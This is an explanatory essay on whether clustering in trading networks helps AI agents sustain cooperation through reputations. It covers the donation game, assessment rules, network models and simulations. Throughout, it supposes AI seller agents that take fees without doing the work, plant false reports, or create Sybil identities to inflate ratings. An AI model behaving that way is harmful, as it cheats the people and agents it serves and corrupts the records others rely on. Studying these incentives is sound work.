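# Does clustering promote cooperation among AI agents that track reputations, and does it survive replaced agents and false reports?

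## How reputation sustains cooperation and what clustering measures

Indirect reciprocity is the practice of helping those who have a record of helping others. Biologists and economists use it to explain how people cooperate with strangers. The same question now arises for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for an owner with little supervision) because they have begun to buy services from one another. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where AI agents hire each other and settle payments on their own, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Agents there can also build lasting reputations, as Ramesh (2026) reported in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*.

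Suppose an agent that writes market reports pays another agent to clean a table of prices. The seller can do the work, which uses computing time, or return the table almost untouched and keep the fee. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight, so a human is unlikely to check. If the two agents never meet again, the buyer cannot retaliate, but it can warn others. The warning harms the seller most if it reaches the agents the seller hopes to serve next. That is more likely where an agent's partners also deal with one another, a property network researchers call clustering. Does clustering make agents that track reputations more cooperative, and does the gain last when some reports are false or the seller can return under a new name?

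### The donation game

The donation game reduces the seller's choice to two numbers. A donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b, or refuse. When two players make this choice about each other simultaneously, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn b − c if both help, and nothing if both refuse. If only one helps, the helper loses c and the other earns b. Each player therefore earns c more by refusing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both helped. Any game whose payoffs rank in the same order is also a prisoner's dilemma. David-Barrett (2022), in *Clustering Drives Cooperation on Reputation Networks, All Else Fixed*, uses payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 1.5 for cheating a cooperator, −1.6 for cooperating and being cheated, and 0 for mutual cheating. No single pair of b and c produces all four payoffs.

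A paid job fits the donation game only roughly. The buyer pays first and the seller then decides whether to do the job properly, so it is mostly the seller who is tempted to cheat. This is closer to the trust game, which Nowak and Sigmund (2005) describe in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*. One player hands over money, the sum triples, and the other player can send some of it back or keep it all. The donation game still captures what matters for reputation, which is that one agent gives something up now (by doing the job properly) and another benefits.

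Among anonymous strangers, agents that refuse to help earn more than agents that help. Suppose a population has six agents that always help and five that always refuse, and each agent meets every other equally often. Each act of help gives the recipient b = 4 and takes c = 2 from the helper. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives formulas for the average payoffs in such a population. The helpers earn 4 × 5/10 − 2 = 0 per meeting, and the refusers earn 4 × 6/10 = 2.4. If agents copy whichever behaviour earns more, or owners retire the agents that earn less, the helpers disappear. Every agent then earns 0 per meeting, whereas eleven helpers would have earned 2 each.

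Two agents that expect to meet again can sustain cooperation because each can punish the other later for cheating. Strangers who meet only once can't. A cheated agent could respond by refusing to help everyone from then on, but Nowak and Sigmund point out that this hurts many innocent agents and reaches the original cheater only after many rounds. To direct punishment at the cheater, the other agents need to know who did what.

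A reputation supplies this knowledge. In the simplest version, each player has an image score, which rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when it refuses. Some players, called discriminators, help only those with a high enough score. Refusing still saves a player c, but the player may later miss out on b as a result. If q is the probability that the next potential donor knows the refuser's reputation, the expected loss is roughly q × b, so helping is the better choice once q × b exceeds c. This is a heuristic, since it assumes that each refusal forfeits exactly one later benefit, but it gives the condition that Nowak and Sigmund state for indirect reciprocity, q > c/b. With c at 2 and b at 4, more than half of the potential donors must know the refuser's reputation. If cleaning the table costs ten cents of computing and is worth a dollar to the buyer, more than one in ten is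 enough.

That condition assumes that everyone meets at random, so it has no term for a network. One way clustering could matter is by raising q among the agents a cheater will meet next.

People behave roughly as the model predicts. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes an experiment Milinski ran with Claus Wedekind on eight groups of ten Swiss students. A donor could pay 2 francs to give another student 4, and the experimenters made sure that the receiver could not return the favour directly. All the students played under pseudonyms and could see the receiver's earlier choices. Nowak and Sigmund report that, across experiments of this type, players with better image scores received more, and many players became more than twice as likely to give when they knew that others would learn of it.

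Reciprocity through third parties can be downstream or upstream. Under downstream reciprocity, an agent helps you because you helped others. Under upstream reciprocity, an agent helps you because somebody else helped it. *Clustering in Large Networks Does Not Promote Upstream Reciprocity* (Masuda, 2011) studies the upstream form, which needs no record of the recipient but is easier to exploit, because the help does not go to those who gave any. Short loops matter for downstream reciprocity because they carry news. They also matter for upstream reciprocity, because a chain of favours can hold together when help returns to the giver after a few steps.

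One of the two patterns can occur without the other. In *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, experimenters sent requests for help to members of a community who provide services to one another. A requester's history of helping strongly raised the chance of a positive reply, but past help received by the person asked did not. "Indirect reciprocity" without a qualifier usually means the downstream kind, which marketplace ratings are meant to create.

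### Counting triangles

The clustering coefficient, C, is the share of pairs of an agent's partners that are also partners of each other, averaged over all agents. Suppose the report-writing agent has four partners: a data collector, a table cleaner, a translator and a fact-checker. These four make six pairs. If the collector deals with the cleaner and the translator deals with the fact-checker, and those are the only links among them, then two of the six pairs are linked and the agent's own coefficient is 1/3. *Cycles and clustering in bipartite networks*, by Lind, González and Herrmann, gives the same calculation as 2t/(k(k − 1)), where k is the agent's degree, or number of partners, and t is the number of links among those partners. In this example, that is 2 × 2/(4 × 3) = 1/3. Each linked pair forms a triangle with the agent, which is why researchers often speak of counting triangles.

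Adding links would raise both C and the degree, and agents with more partners differ in other ways. A fair test therefore holds size and degree fixed. David-Barrett does this with networks of ten agents who have four partners each. Fifty-nine distinct networks fit these constraints, and their average clustering ranges from 0% to 70%.

Two networks can each have ten agents and twenty links but differ in their clustering coefficient, C. In the first, the agents sit in a circle, and each is linked to the two nearest on either side. Three of the six pairs among any agent's partners are linked, so C is 1/2. In the second, the agents are split into two groups of five, and each is linked to four of the five agents in the other group. An agent's partners are then all in the same group, which has no links within it, so C is 0.

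Path length, the number of links on the shortest route between two agents, happens to average 5/3 in both networks, but in larger networks it usually differs. In the same kind of circle with a thousand agents, C is still 1/2, but the average path length grows to about 125 links. If a thousand agents are linked at random, with four partners each, C falls almost to zero and the average path length is between five and six. Because these two networks differ in both clustering and path length, a difference in cooperation could come from the triangles or from how far a report has to travel. Masuda's set of networks includes a way to separate these effects. Moving a small fraction of the circle's links to random places greatly shortens the paths but keeps most of the triangles.

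### Dealings and reports

The interaction graph, which is the network discussed so far, links agents that deal with each other. The reporting graph links each agent to those whose reports it can hear or read. The two graphs can differ. Some models use the same graph for both and others don't, and the choice is sometimes easy to miss.

In David-Barrett's model, agents gossip only with those they play against, which is why triangles matter there. For one agent's warning to help another, the two must be partners, the sender must have dealt with the cheater, and the receiver must be due to deal with the cheater too. Those three links form a triangle.

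Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks*, separate the interaction graph from the reporting graph. Their 400 agents sit on a circle and play only with their neighbours, so the interaction graph is sparse, but every agent updates its opinion of every donor, which makes the reporting graph complete. A public register of ratings that any agent can read has much the same effect. Agents can then learn each other's reputations without triangles among trading partners, so if clustering still matters in such a market, it must be for some other reason.

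In a market where some agents only buy and others only sell, the clustering coefficient of the interaction graph is zero, however tightly knit the market is. Every deal joins a buyer to a seller, but a triangle would require two agents on the same side to trade with each other. Lind and colleagues found no triangles among the 84 links in a record of 82 people and their heterosexual contacts, which is two-sided in the same way.

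Such a market can still have closure in its reporting graph, where two customers of the same seller may exchange reports although they never trade with each other. It can also have closure in the overlap between customers, when customers of one seller share other sellers too. Lind and colleagues propose a second coefficient, which counts squares instead of triangles and measures how often two partners of an agent share another partner. Suppose a seller has two buyers that both also buy from a second seller, and each buyer has one more seller that the other doesn't use. The coefficient is then 1/2. It would be 1 if the buyers shared all their sellers and 0 if they shared only the first seller.

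The two kinds of closure serve different purposes. Buyers who share several sellers can use each other's reports, but sharing sellers doesn't give them a way to exchange those reports. Many agent markets are also only partly two-sided. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) expect agents to act as buyers, sellers, intermediaries and evaluators, and an agent that resells what it buys can be part of an ordinary triangle.

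### From an action to a reputation

Observers also need an assessment rule, which turns what an agent did into an opinion of it. In the rules that theorists study most, a reputation is either good or bad. The observer judges the donor by its action and, in most of these rules, by the recipient's reputation. Sasaki and colleagues compare four such rules, and the table gives the reputation that a donor earns under each.

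| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

All four rules agree when the recipient is good, but they differ on how to judge an agent that meets a cheat. If the table cleaner has a bad reputation and the translator turns down its request for a job, image scoring gives the translator a bad reputation too, even though it was punishing a cheat. Agents that care about their own standing therefore have a reason to serve cheats. Simple standing and stern judging excuse the refusal. If the translator serves the cheat anyway, it keeps its good reputation under simple standing but loses it under stern judging, the rule that Pacheco,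 Santos and Chalub (2006) introduced in *Stern-Judging*. Shunning gives a bad reputation to any agent that meets a bad recipient, whatever it does. Nowak and Sigmund call that grossly unfair, though they note that shunning won a computer tournament with errors in perception and few rounds.

To excuse a justified refusal, an observer must know the recipient's reputation at the time, which depends on how the recipient treated its own recipients, and on their reputations in turn. Image scoring requires knowing only the act itself. It is cruder, but it relies on fewer reports that could be mistaken or falsified.

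The rules' effects also depend on who does the judging. Under public assessment, all agents share one opinion of each agent. Sasaki and colleagues model this with one observer whose verdicts, including mistakes, everyone adopts. Under private assessment, each agent forms its own opinions and makes its own mistakes. If two observers each misjudge an act 1% of the time, independently, they will disagree about it in 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, of cases. One disagreement can then lead to others. Suppose two observers both use stern judging, but one thinks the table cleaner is good and the other thinks it is bad. When the translator helps the cleaner, the first observer judges the translator good and the second judges it bad, so they now disagree about two agents. In simulations, such disagreements undermine some rules much more than others.

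Today's AI agents can base reputations on three main sources. Ratings are usually numbers that customers leave after a job. Logs record past messages and actions, which another agent can read and interpret for itself. Public registries hold feedback records, which under the ERC-8004 standard contain a score, two short tags and sometimes a link to a file with the task and proof of payment (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*). Gatta and colleagues also distinguish the level of a reputation from its maturity, so a score of 95 from three jobs counts for less than the same score from three thousand.

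A public registry lets all agents read the same reports, but it differs from public assessment because each agent may still weigh those reports by its own rule. Two agents can therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same records.

### Error, lying, identity reset and Sybil attack

So far we have assumed that a reputation belongs to one lasting agent and reflects what that agent did. This assumption can fail in several ways, which need different remedies.

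Honest errors can give a few bad marks even to an agent that always means to help. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, distinguish an error in action, where a donor means to help but fails, from an error in assessment, where an observer records the opposite of what its rule prescribes. A seller whose server crashes halfway through a job makes the first kind of error, and a buyer that marks a correct file as corrupt makes the second. If both error rates are 1%, observers will see an agent that always means to help a good recipient as doing so about 98% of the time.

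Some false reports are deliberate. A competitor may invent a complaint, or two agents may agree to praise each other. Gossip can bring a population to a common view, as Nowak and Sigmund observe, but it can also spread false rumours. A misreport is any false statement about conduct, whether it results from error, malice or collusion. The remedy depends on the cause, because independent errors tend to average out as reports accumulate, whereas a liar can keep lying about a chosen target.

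In an identity reset, which economists also call whitewashing, the reports about a cheater may all be true, but the cheater drops the identity they refer to and enters again under a new one. The reset cost, which is whatever the cheater loses or pays to regain a trusted position, discourages this. Gatta and colleagues stress that this cost is more than the fee for opening an account. A new identity may cost almost nothing, but its owner may wait a long time before customers entrust it with valuable work. If newcomers quickly win that trust, the threat of a bad reputation loses most of its deterrent effect.

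In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities that pose as independent agents. The party can use them as fresh names for later resets, but their more immediate use is to corrupt ratings. For example, if a seller has three honest ratings that average 20 out of 100, and its owner creates 27 more identities that each leave a rating of 100, the average rises to 92 even though the honest ratings haven't changed.

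Sybil identities also distort the measure of clustering, because C is calculated from links between identities, not between the parties behind them. If one owner sets up five identities and has each trade only with the other four, each has a clustering coefficient of 1. To anyone who sees only the links, they look like the most closely knit group in the market.

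## The case that clustering promotes cooperation

The case for clustering depends on triangles in which a cheater, its victim and its next customer all deal with one another. If agents pass news only to those they deal with, the victim in each triangle can warn the next customer directly.

Sociologists had a version of this idea before economists modelled it. Coleman (1988), in *The Creation and Destruction of Social Capital*, calls the property closure and gives the example of two children who see each other every day at school. Their parents can discuss the children's behaviour, agree on what is acceptable and enforce it only if they know each other too. Coleman based the idea on data from over a thousand American high schools. The dropout rate in Catholic schools was less than a quarter of the rate in public schools and less than a third of the rate in other private schools. Schools that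 served other religious communities did nearly as well, while Catholic pupils at other schools did not share the advantage, so he credited the community around the school rather than the religion. Closure is his explanation of this pattern, but the data don't test it directly because he didn't measure friendships among parents.

Closure in Coleman's sense does more than spread information. *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, his article from the same year, ties closure to obligations and social norms, and treats information channels as a separate form of social capital. A third party can support cooperation by telling others about a cheat or by punishing the cheat, and the formal models differ in which they include.

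### How far a cheater gets

A small calculation shows how much it could help for partners to warn each other about a cheater. Suppose a cheater has k partners and meets them one at a time. Any two of those partners are linked with probability C, independently of other pairs. After meeting the cheater, each partner warns every partner it is linked to, even if it avoided being cheated because it had been warned itself. An agent refuses to deal with the cheater after a single warning.

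The first partner is bound to be a victim. The second is a victim only if it has no link to the first, which has probability 1 − C. The third must have no link to either of the first two, which has probability (1 − C)², and so on. The expected number of victims, V, is the sum of these terms:

V = 1 + (1 − C) + (1 − C)² + … + (1 − C)^(k−1) = [1 − (1 − C)^k]/C

With four partners, V is 4 when C is 0, about 2.5 when C is 0.3 and about 1.4 when C is 0.7. As k grows, V approaches 1/C, so a cheater whose partners have a C of 0.3 can expect just over three victims whether it has ten partners or a hundred. If only victims warn others, V with four partners rises to 2.7 when C is 0.3 and 1.7 when C is 0.7.

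In David-Barrett's model, a cheater earns 1.5 from each victim, an honest deal earns 1, and a meeting with a forewarned partner earns nothing. With these payoffs, an honest agent earns 4 over one round of four partners. A cheater earns 6 if the clustering coefficient C is 0, 3.8 if it is 0.3, and 2.1 if it is 0.7. Cheating therefore earns more than honesty only when C is below about 0.27.

Partners usually deal more than once, so a cheater also loses later business. Werner Raub and Jeroen Weesie modelled the consequences in 1990, in what Raub, Frey and Buskens (2014) call probably the first game-theoretic model of network effects. *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016) describes a version with six agents, though its laboratory test found no gain in cooperation. In every period, each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with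 each of two others. All the agents follow a trigger strategy, in which they cooperate with a partner until they learn that it has cheated somebody, and then never cooperate with it again. Agents learn only about their own dealings in one condition and about everyone's in the other.

Let T be the payoff for cheating a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual cheating. Let π be the chance that a given pair meets in a given period, and β the weight that an agent gives to the next period relative to the present one. Cooperation can last if β exceeds these thresholds:

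- (T − R)/(T − P) when agents learn about all dealings
- (T − R)/[T − P − (1 − π)(R − P)] when they learn only about their own

With Corten and colleagues' payoffs (T = 60, R = 40, P = 20) and π = 2/5, the threshold is 1/2 if news travels and 5/7 if it doesn't. An agent that values the next period at 60% of the present one would therefore cooperate only if news travels.

The gap comes from the term with 1 − π, the chance that a given partner doesn't meet the cheater this period. The cheater can still exploit such partners later, unless news has already put them on guard. The model supports the idea that warnings deter cheats by reaching partners before the cheater does, but it doesn't yet show that triangles promote cooperation. In both conditions any two of the six agents may meet, so the interaction graph has a C of 1 throughout, and only the reporting graph changes.

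### Cliques and short loops

The argument depends on triangles when news can travel only along the links used for trade. *Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies* (Ali and Miller, 2013) analyses that case. Pairs of partners meet at random times and choose how much to put at stake, and each agent sees only its own dealings. At stakes of φ, each partner earns φ if both cooperate. In the paper's example, an agent that cheats a cooperator earns φ + φ², so the temptation to cheat grows faster than the reward for cooperating. A network supports more cooperation if partners can trust each other at higher stakes.

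Ali and Miller begin with three agents, Ann, Bob and Carol, who all deal with one another. Each pair meets at an average rate λ, and agents discount the future at a rate r. If Bob alone punishes Ann for cheating him, the highest safe stakes are λ/r. If everyone saw every deal as it happened, Ann would lose Carol's business too, and the limit would double to 2λ/r.

In the case in between, news of cheating spreads through further cheating rather than conversation, which economists call contagion. Once Ann has cheated Bob, he cheats Carol at their next meeting, and Carol then stops cooperating with everyone. Ann can still profit from cheating Carol, but only if she meets Carol before Bob does. That risk raises the highest safe stakes to (λ/r) × (r + 4λ)/(r + 3λ). When λ/r is 10, the limits are 10 if only the victim punishes, 13.2 with contagion and 20 if everyone sees everything.

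Six agents with two partners each can form a ring, where C is 0, or two separate triangles, where C is 1. In the ring, news about Ann has to pass through four other agents before it reaches her other partner. By Ali and Miller's formula, the highest safe stakes are 10.3 in the ring and 13.2 in the triangles.

Their main theorem generalises this. If no agent can have more than d partners, no network gives a higher average payoff than one divided into separate cliques (groups in which everyone deals with everyone else) of d + 1 agents. This holds however patient the agents are and however often they meet. The proof covers equilibria in which behaviour stays constant as long as nobody deviates, and it assumes that an agent gains more by cooperating when its partner cooperates too.

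This is the strongest theoretical support for clustering, but the formula for rings also shows that triangles aren't necessary. A ring of four agents contains no triangle, and its limit is 11.3, which is still better than 10. The important factor is how soon news of the cheating reaches the cheater's other partners, and a triangle is the shortest loop it can travel. Ali and Miller therefore define their own measure, viscosity, which is the chance that Ann can exploit Carol before Carol can punish her, discounted for the delay. They mention the clustering coefficient as one of several measures that lack a foundation in strategic play over time.

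The theorem also leaves out some disadvantages of cliques. Every partnership in the model is equally valuable, so agents lose nothing by dealing only inside their own group. An agent that writes market reports might well lose something if the only good translator belonged to another clique. Contagion is also a harsh way to spread news, because a single cheat ends cooperation for the whole group, including its innocent members. *Seeking Relationship Support* makes this objection to the early theory and points out that the models that avoided contagion assumed reports were truthful. In *Cooperation on Social Networks*, a talk on this line of work, Ali likewise warned that the usual assumption that victims always report cheating may be less innocuous than it seems.

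### A partner in common

Ali and Miller distinguish between a network's effect on who can punish a cheat and its effect on how quickly they find out whom to punish. Their model is about speed. A triangle can still matter when everyone learns everything immediately, because the partner shared by the cheat and the victim can stop doing business with the cheat.

*Trust and Social Collateral* gives an example in which friendships serve as security for a loan. If a borrower and a lender have a friendship worth 2, the lender can safely lend up to 2, because a borrower who defaults loses the friendship. If they also share a friend whose ties to the two are worth 3 and 4, the limit rises by 3, the value of the weaker tie, to 5.

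*Social Capital and Social Quilts* (Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan, 2012) builds a theory of favours on this. It studies societies in which any two people meet too rarely to keep up an exchange of favours by themselves, but the threat of losing several relationships at once can sustain it. Such a threat is not always believable. If Ann lets Bob down, Carol may have no reason to end a friendship with Ann that still suits them both. In a triangle, however, each friendship may last only because of the other two, so when the tie between Ann and Bob breaks, the tie between Ann and Carol breaks as well. Jackson and colleagues show that if neighbours must be able to enforce the arrangement locally, and people must still want to carry out the punishment when the time comes, every link needs "support", meaning that the two people it joins have a friend in common. When everyone's situation is alike, the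 networks that meet these conditions are "social quilts", in which cliques join up in a tree-like pattern.

Support is a property of a link, while a clustering coefficient is a property of an agent, and the two can differ widely. *A Typology of Social Capital and Associated Network Measures* (Jackson, 2017) gives the example of a person at the center of many triangles. With eight triangles, this person has sixteen friends in eight linked pairs. All sixteen friendships have support, but only 8 of the 120 possible pairs of friends are linked, so the person's clustering coefficient is 1/15.

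The difference affects how many partners a cheater can exploit. If the agent at the centre cheats and meets its sixteen partners one by one, it can exploit one member of each pair before that member warns the other, which makes eight victims. If the eight links instead all fall among five of the partners, the coefficient is still 1/15, but the other eleven partners have nobody to warn them. The cheater can exploit all eleven and at least one of the five, which makes at least twelve victims.

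In Jackson's example, every link has support although one agent has a low coefficient. The average C is still about 0.95, because each of the sixteen outer agents has just two partners, who are linked. In a grid, every link can have support even when the average is low. If nine agents are arranged in three rows of three and each deals with everyone in its row and column, every link has support, but each agent has four partners and a coefficient of 1/3. A high average can also occur without support for every link. Suppose two cliques of five each lose one link, and two new links between the cliques pair up the four agents that lost a partner. C is then 0.7, but neither of the new links has support.

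*The Local Approach to Causal Inference under Network Interference* (2021) reports that clustering has no further effect on favours in Jackson and colleagues' model once we account for which links have support. A link has support when the two agents it joins have a partner in common. The paper also reports that Jackson and colleagues count real networks with low clustering and high support as evidence for their theory. If they are right, a market designer should check whether each linked pair has a common partner, and a high average C is only a rough sign that most do. In a market of pure buyers and pure sellers, no trading link has support.

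### Cheating everyone at once

All of these arguments assume that a cheater deals with its partners one at a time. If it can cheat them all at once, the advantage of clustering disappears, because a warning helps only agents that have not yet been cheated, and none are left by the time the first victim warns the others. Every partner will refuse to deal with the cheater from then on, but each would have done so from its own experience, without a warning.

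This also follows from the formulas. In Raub and Weesie's model, if every pair meets in every period, π is 1 and the two thresholds for β are equal. In Ali and Miller's triangle, Ann could cheat Bob and Carol at the same time, and the highest safe stakes would fall back to λ/r. Losing two partnerships would deter her no more than losing one did, because she would also gain from cheating both partners. For the same reason, losing a shared friend would no longer be an extra penalty.

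Some cheaters can take on several partners at once, but not all of them. The table gives the expected number of victims among four partners under the assumptions used for V, plus the assumption that partners in the same batch cannot warn each other.

| C among the partners | One at a time | Two at a time | All four at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4 |

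This objection matters more for software than for people. A human tradesman can do only so many jobs in a week, whereas an AI agent may be able to accept a hundred in the same minute. Slow detection has the same effect as simultaneous cheating. If a buyer takes an hour to notice that its table of prices is still full of errors, and the seller finishes a job every minute, about sixty customers will have paid before the first warning goes out. Clustering can protect only later customers. A limit on how many unfinished or unchecked jobs a seller may have would make its customers queue up again, giving warnings time to reach those still waiting.

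### What simulations find

David-Barrett's simulations are the most direct test of clustering with size and degree held fixed. In each of his 59 ten-agent networks, one randomly chosen agent is a cheater and the other nine are cooperators. At first, every agent trusts every other. Random pairs of partners then meet, and after each meeting, each agent expects its partner to act the same way next time. A cooperator cheats a partner it believes to be a cheater, so an agent caught cheating once never regains that partner's trust.

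Agents also consider their trusted friends' opinions of their current partner. For each network, David-Barrett ran the simulation 1,000 times and recorded the threshold number of meetings above which cooperators earn more than the cheater. The threshold falls as C rises and drops below 1 when C is above about 30%.

That threshold makes sense as a number of meetings per connection. It can't be meetings per agent, because a cheater earns 1.5 from its first meeting when honesty would have earned 1, so cheating is always ahead after one meeting. With meetings counted per connection, a threshold below 1 means that cheating becomes a losing strategy before the cheater has met all four of its partners, which is how David-Barrett interprets it.

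The gossip rule is more puzzling. As printed in both the preprint and the published version, an agent that has had no bad experience with a partner distrusts it if the number of trusted friends who call it a cheater, divided by k + 1, is at least one half. With k = 4, this takes three friends. The suspect is one of the agent's four partners, so the other three would all have to call it a cheater, and each would need to have dealt with it. That is rarely possible even in fairly clustered networks. In the ten-agent circle, for instance, C is 1/2, but two partners have at most two other partners in common, so gossip could never make an agent distrust a partner. It is hard to see how such a rule could push the threshold below 1 whenever C is 30% or more, so the simulations probably used a looser one.

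A rule under which one warning is enough would fit the reported 30% better. In the calculation with V, cheating within one round of four partners stops benefiting the cheater at a C of about 0.27. This compares the cheater's earnings with what it would have earned by being honest. David-Barrett compares them with the average cooperator's earnings, which the cheater has reduced, and that raises the threshold to about 0.42. The reported 30% lies between these two values. This is only a rough check, since partners in the simulations meet at random and not in orderly rounds.

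In the simulations, every agent reports honestly and never makes a mistake, and gossip doesn't work at all in a network without triangles, so part of the benefit of triangles is built into the model. The simulations estimate how much gossip through triangles adds to cooperation, but they don't show whether agents would need it if they could also hear from strangers or read a public register.

In David-Barrett's supplementary results, the benefit of clustering also shrinks as the number of cheaters rises. He presents the model as explaining how a cooperative group stays cooperative, not how cooperation begins.

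Path length is a further worry because it can differ even between networks this small. Ten agents with four partners each can be linked so that there are no triangles and everyone is within two steps of everyone else, for an average path of about 1.56 links. The network made of two nearly complete groups of five has a C of 0.7 and an average path of 1.8. If shorter paths help cooperation, the clustered network is at a disadvantage, so path length can't explain David-Barrett's result. Gossip in his model travels only one step in any case. In larger networks, distance may matter in its own right. Chandrasekhar (2014) reports an experiment in 34 Indian villages that assigned people random partners for high-stakes games and varied whether contracts were enforced. Socially close pairs cooperated even without enforcement, but distant pairs did not.

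Avin and Dayan-Rosenman (2007), in *Evolutionary Reputation Games On Social Networks*, come closer to separating the effect of clustering from that of distance. They ran an evolutionary model of indirect reciprocity on networks that all had short average paths but differed in clustering. More clustering could promote cooperation but, to their surprise, it also made the population take longer to settle.

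Avin and Dayan-Rosenman explain the result as a trade-off between memory and speed. A population whose members remember more past dealings, or keep track of more people, can reach cooperation quickly. One with poorer memories may still get there, but more slowly, and the degree of clustering controls the trade-off. By that logic, AI agents with large memories might need less clustering than people do. Avin and Dayan-Rosenman also connect the slower convergence to the observation that groups whose membership changes quickly tend to have low clustering. If owners replace their agents every few weeks, a tightly clustered market may not have time to become cooperative before its members change.

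## The case that the reach of information matters more than clustering

When triangles help agents that gossip, it is because a victim can warn the cheater's next partner. A public record can pass the same warning between any two agents, even if they have no partner in common. On this view, cooperation depends on q, the probability that the next partner knows what the cheater did, and clustering is only one way to raise q.

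The calculation of a cheater's victims shows how little a good record leaves for triangles to do. Suppose the first victim files a report immediately and each later partner reads the record with probability q. Partners also warn each other as before. A later partner then becomes a victim only if it has neither read the record nor received a warning, so the expected number of victims is:

V = 1 + (1 − q) × [(1 − C) + (1 − C)² + … + (1 − C)^(k−1)]

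For a cheater with four partners and no record, raising C from 0 to 0.7 cuts V from 4 to 1.4. If nine in ten partners read a record of the cheater's behavior, the same change cuts V only from 1.3 to 1.04. The record alone (V = 1.3) therefore protects partners better than a very high C alone (V = 1.4).

Ali and Miller's model supports the same conclusion. The highest safe stakes were 13.2 with contagion through a triangle, but 20 if everyone saw every deal. The figure of 20 depends only on how many partners a cheat would lose, so it is the same for six agents in a ring, where C is 0, as for six in two separate triangles.

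But Jackson and colleagues' argument about support still applies when agents have a record, because knowing that another agent cheated doesn't give them a reason to punish it.

### Short loops without reputations

If triangles promote cooperation only by spreading news about cheaters, they should have little effect among agents that can't tell who cheated. Masuda studied such agents in his model of upstream reciprocity, where agents pass on the help they receive.

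He starts from a 1989 model by Boyd and Richerson in which N players form a ring and each can help only the next player. Everyone helps in the first round, and after that a player helps only if it received help in the previous round. Play continues for another round with probability w.

Suppose one player never helps. It saves c in every round, which is worth c(1 + w + w² + …), or c/(1 − w). The next player receives nothing in the opening round and so stops helping in the round after, and the stoppage moves one place around the ring each round. After N − 1 rounds, it reaches the player who helps the refuser. The refuser then loses b in every remaining round, an expected loss of w^(N−1) × b/(1 − w). Helping is better if this loss is larger than the saving:

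w^(N−1) > c/b

When c/b is 1/3, two players need a w above 0.33, three need 0.58 and twenty need 0.94. These values correspond to games that last an average of 1.5, 2.4 and about 18 rounds. Two players repay each other directly, so a triangle is the shortest loop in which reciprocity is indirect. One might therefore expect a large network full of triangles to behave more like many rings of three than like one long ring.

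To test this, Masuda let agents have several partners. Each agent divides its help among all of them, and if it receives less than before, it passes on less. For each network, he calculated the lowest w at which no agent would gain by refusing to help.

Clustering lowered this threshold, but only slightly. Masuda compared clustered and random networks of 20 agents with an average of four partners, and of 200 agents with an average of six. The 20-agent networks hardly differed in how many partners each agent had, and after he rewired a tenth of the circle's links, they hardly differed in average distance either, so he attributes the difference in threshold to clustering. Clustering lowered the threshold by a similarly small amount in networks with hubs (a few agents with very many partners). Those networks needed a higher w overall because they contain many agents with few partners, and such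 an agent can stop helping without much reducing the help that returns to it.

Larger populations needed a higher w, even in types of network whose C hardly changed with size. In most of these networks, the threshold seemed to approach 1. The exception was the circle without any random links, which Masuda considers unrealistic because the distances across it are so long.

Following one unit of help shows why triangles add little. Suppose an agent has four partners, each of which also has four partners. The agent gives each partner a quarter of the unit, and each partner sends a quarter of its share straight back. A quarter of the unit therefore returns after two steps, with or without triangles. Help can return after exactly three steps only through a triangle, and each linked pair of partners returns 1/32 of the unit. In the circle, three of the six pairs are linked, so triangles return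 3/32, or about 9%. Much of the rest moves further away, and if the network is large and has short paths, it may take a long time to come back.

Triangles could still help agents that track reputations. The agents in Masuda's model can't tell which partner gave them less, so they reduce their help to all partners, and most of the punishment falls on agents that did nothing wrong. In David-Barrett's simulations, where clustering did promote cooperation, triangles carry warnings about a particular cheater. Comparing the two models suggests that short loops help little unless agents can use them to find out who cheated.

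### A public log without a network

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) runs the opposite test, giving reputations but no lasting partners to agents run by large language models (LLMs). Its system, ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), has no interaction graph despite its name. The agents play a donation game in random pairs, alternating between giving and receiving. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can never repay or punish its donor.

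Zhu and colleagues first work out when self-interested agents would cooperate. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies that no agent would want to depart from at any point in the game, whatever has happened so far. If everyone knows when the game will end, the only equilibrium is for all donors to refuse. Nobody has a reason to help in the last round, so nobody has a reason to protect a reputation in the round before, and so on back to the start. In a game without a known end, the result depends on who learns what:

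- Under private monitoring, only the donor and recipient know what the donor did, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to refuse.
- Under perfect public monitoring, everyone sees every action, and cooperation can last if γ ≥ c/b, where γ is the discount factor, or the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the present one.
- Under public gossip, only the pair see the action but the recipient sends a message about it to everyone, and cooperation can last under the same condition.

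The condition comes from comparing the payoffs of helping and refusing. A donor that helps loses c now, gains b in the next round, loses c in the round after that, and so on. This is worth −c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − …, which equals (γb − c)/(1 − γ²). A donor that refuses gets nothing from then on, because nobody will help it again. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing when γb ≥ c.

This condition doesn't depend on the number of agents. With c/b at 1/3, a γ of 0.33 is enough for twenty agents or twenty thousand. In the upstream ring, where w has the same role as γ, twenty players needed a w of 0.94. Public reputations therefore let any number of strangers cooperate as easily as two players who repay each other directly. This is the best theoretical argument that reach matters most.

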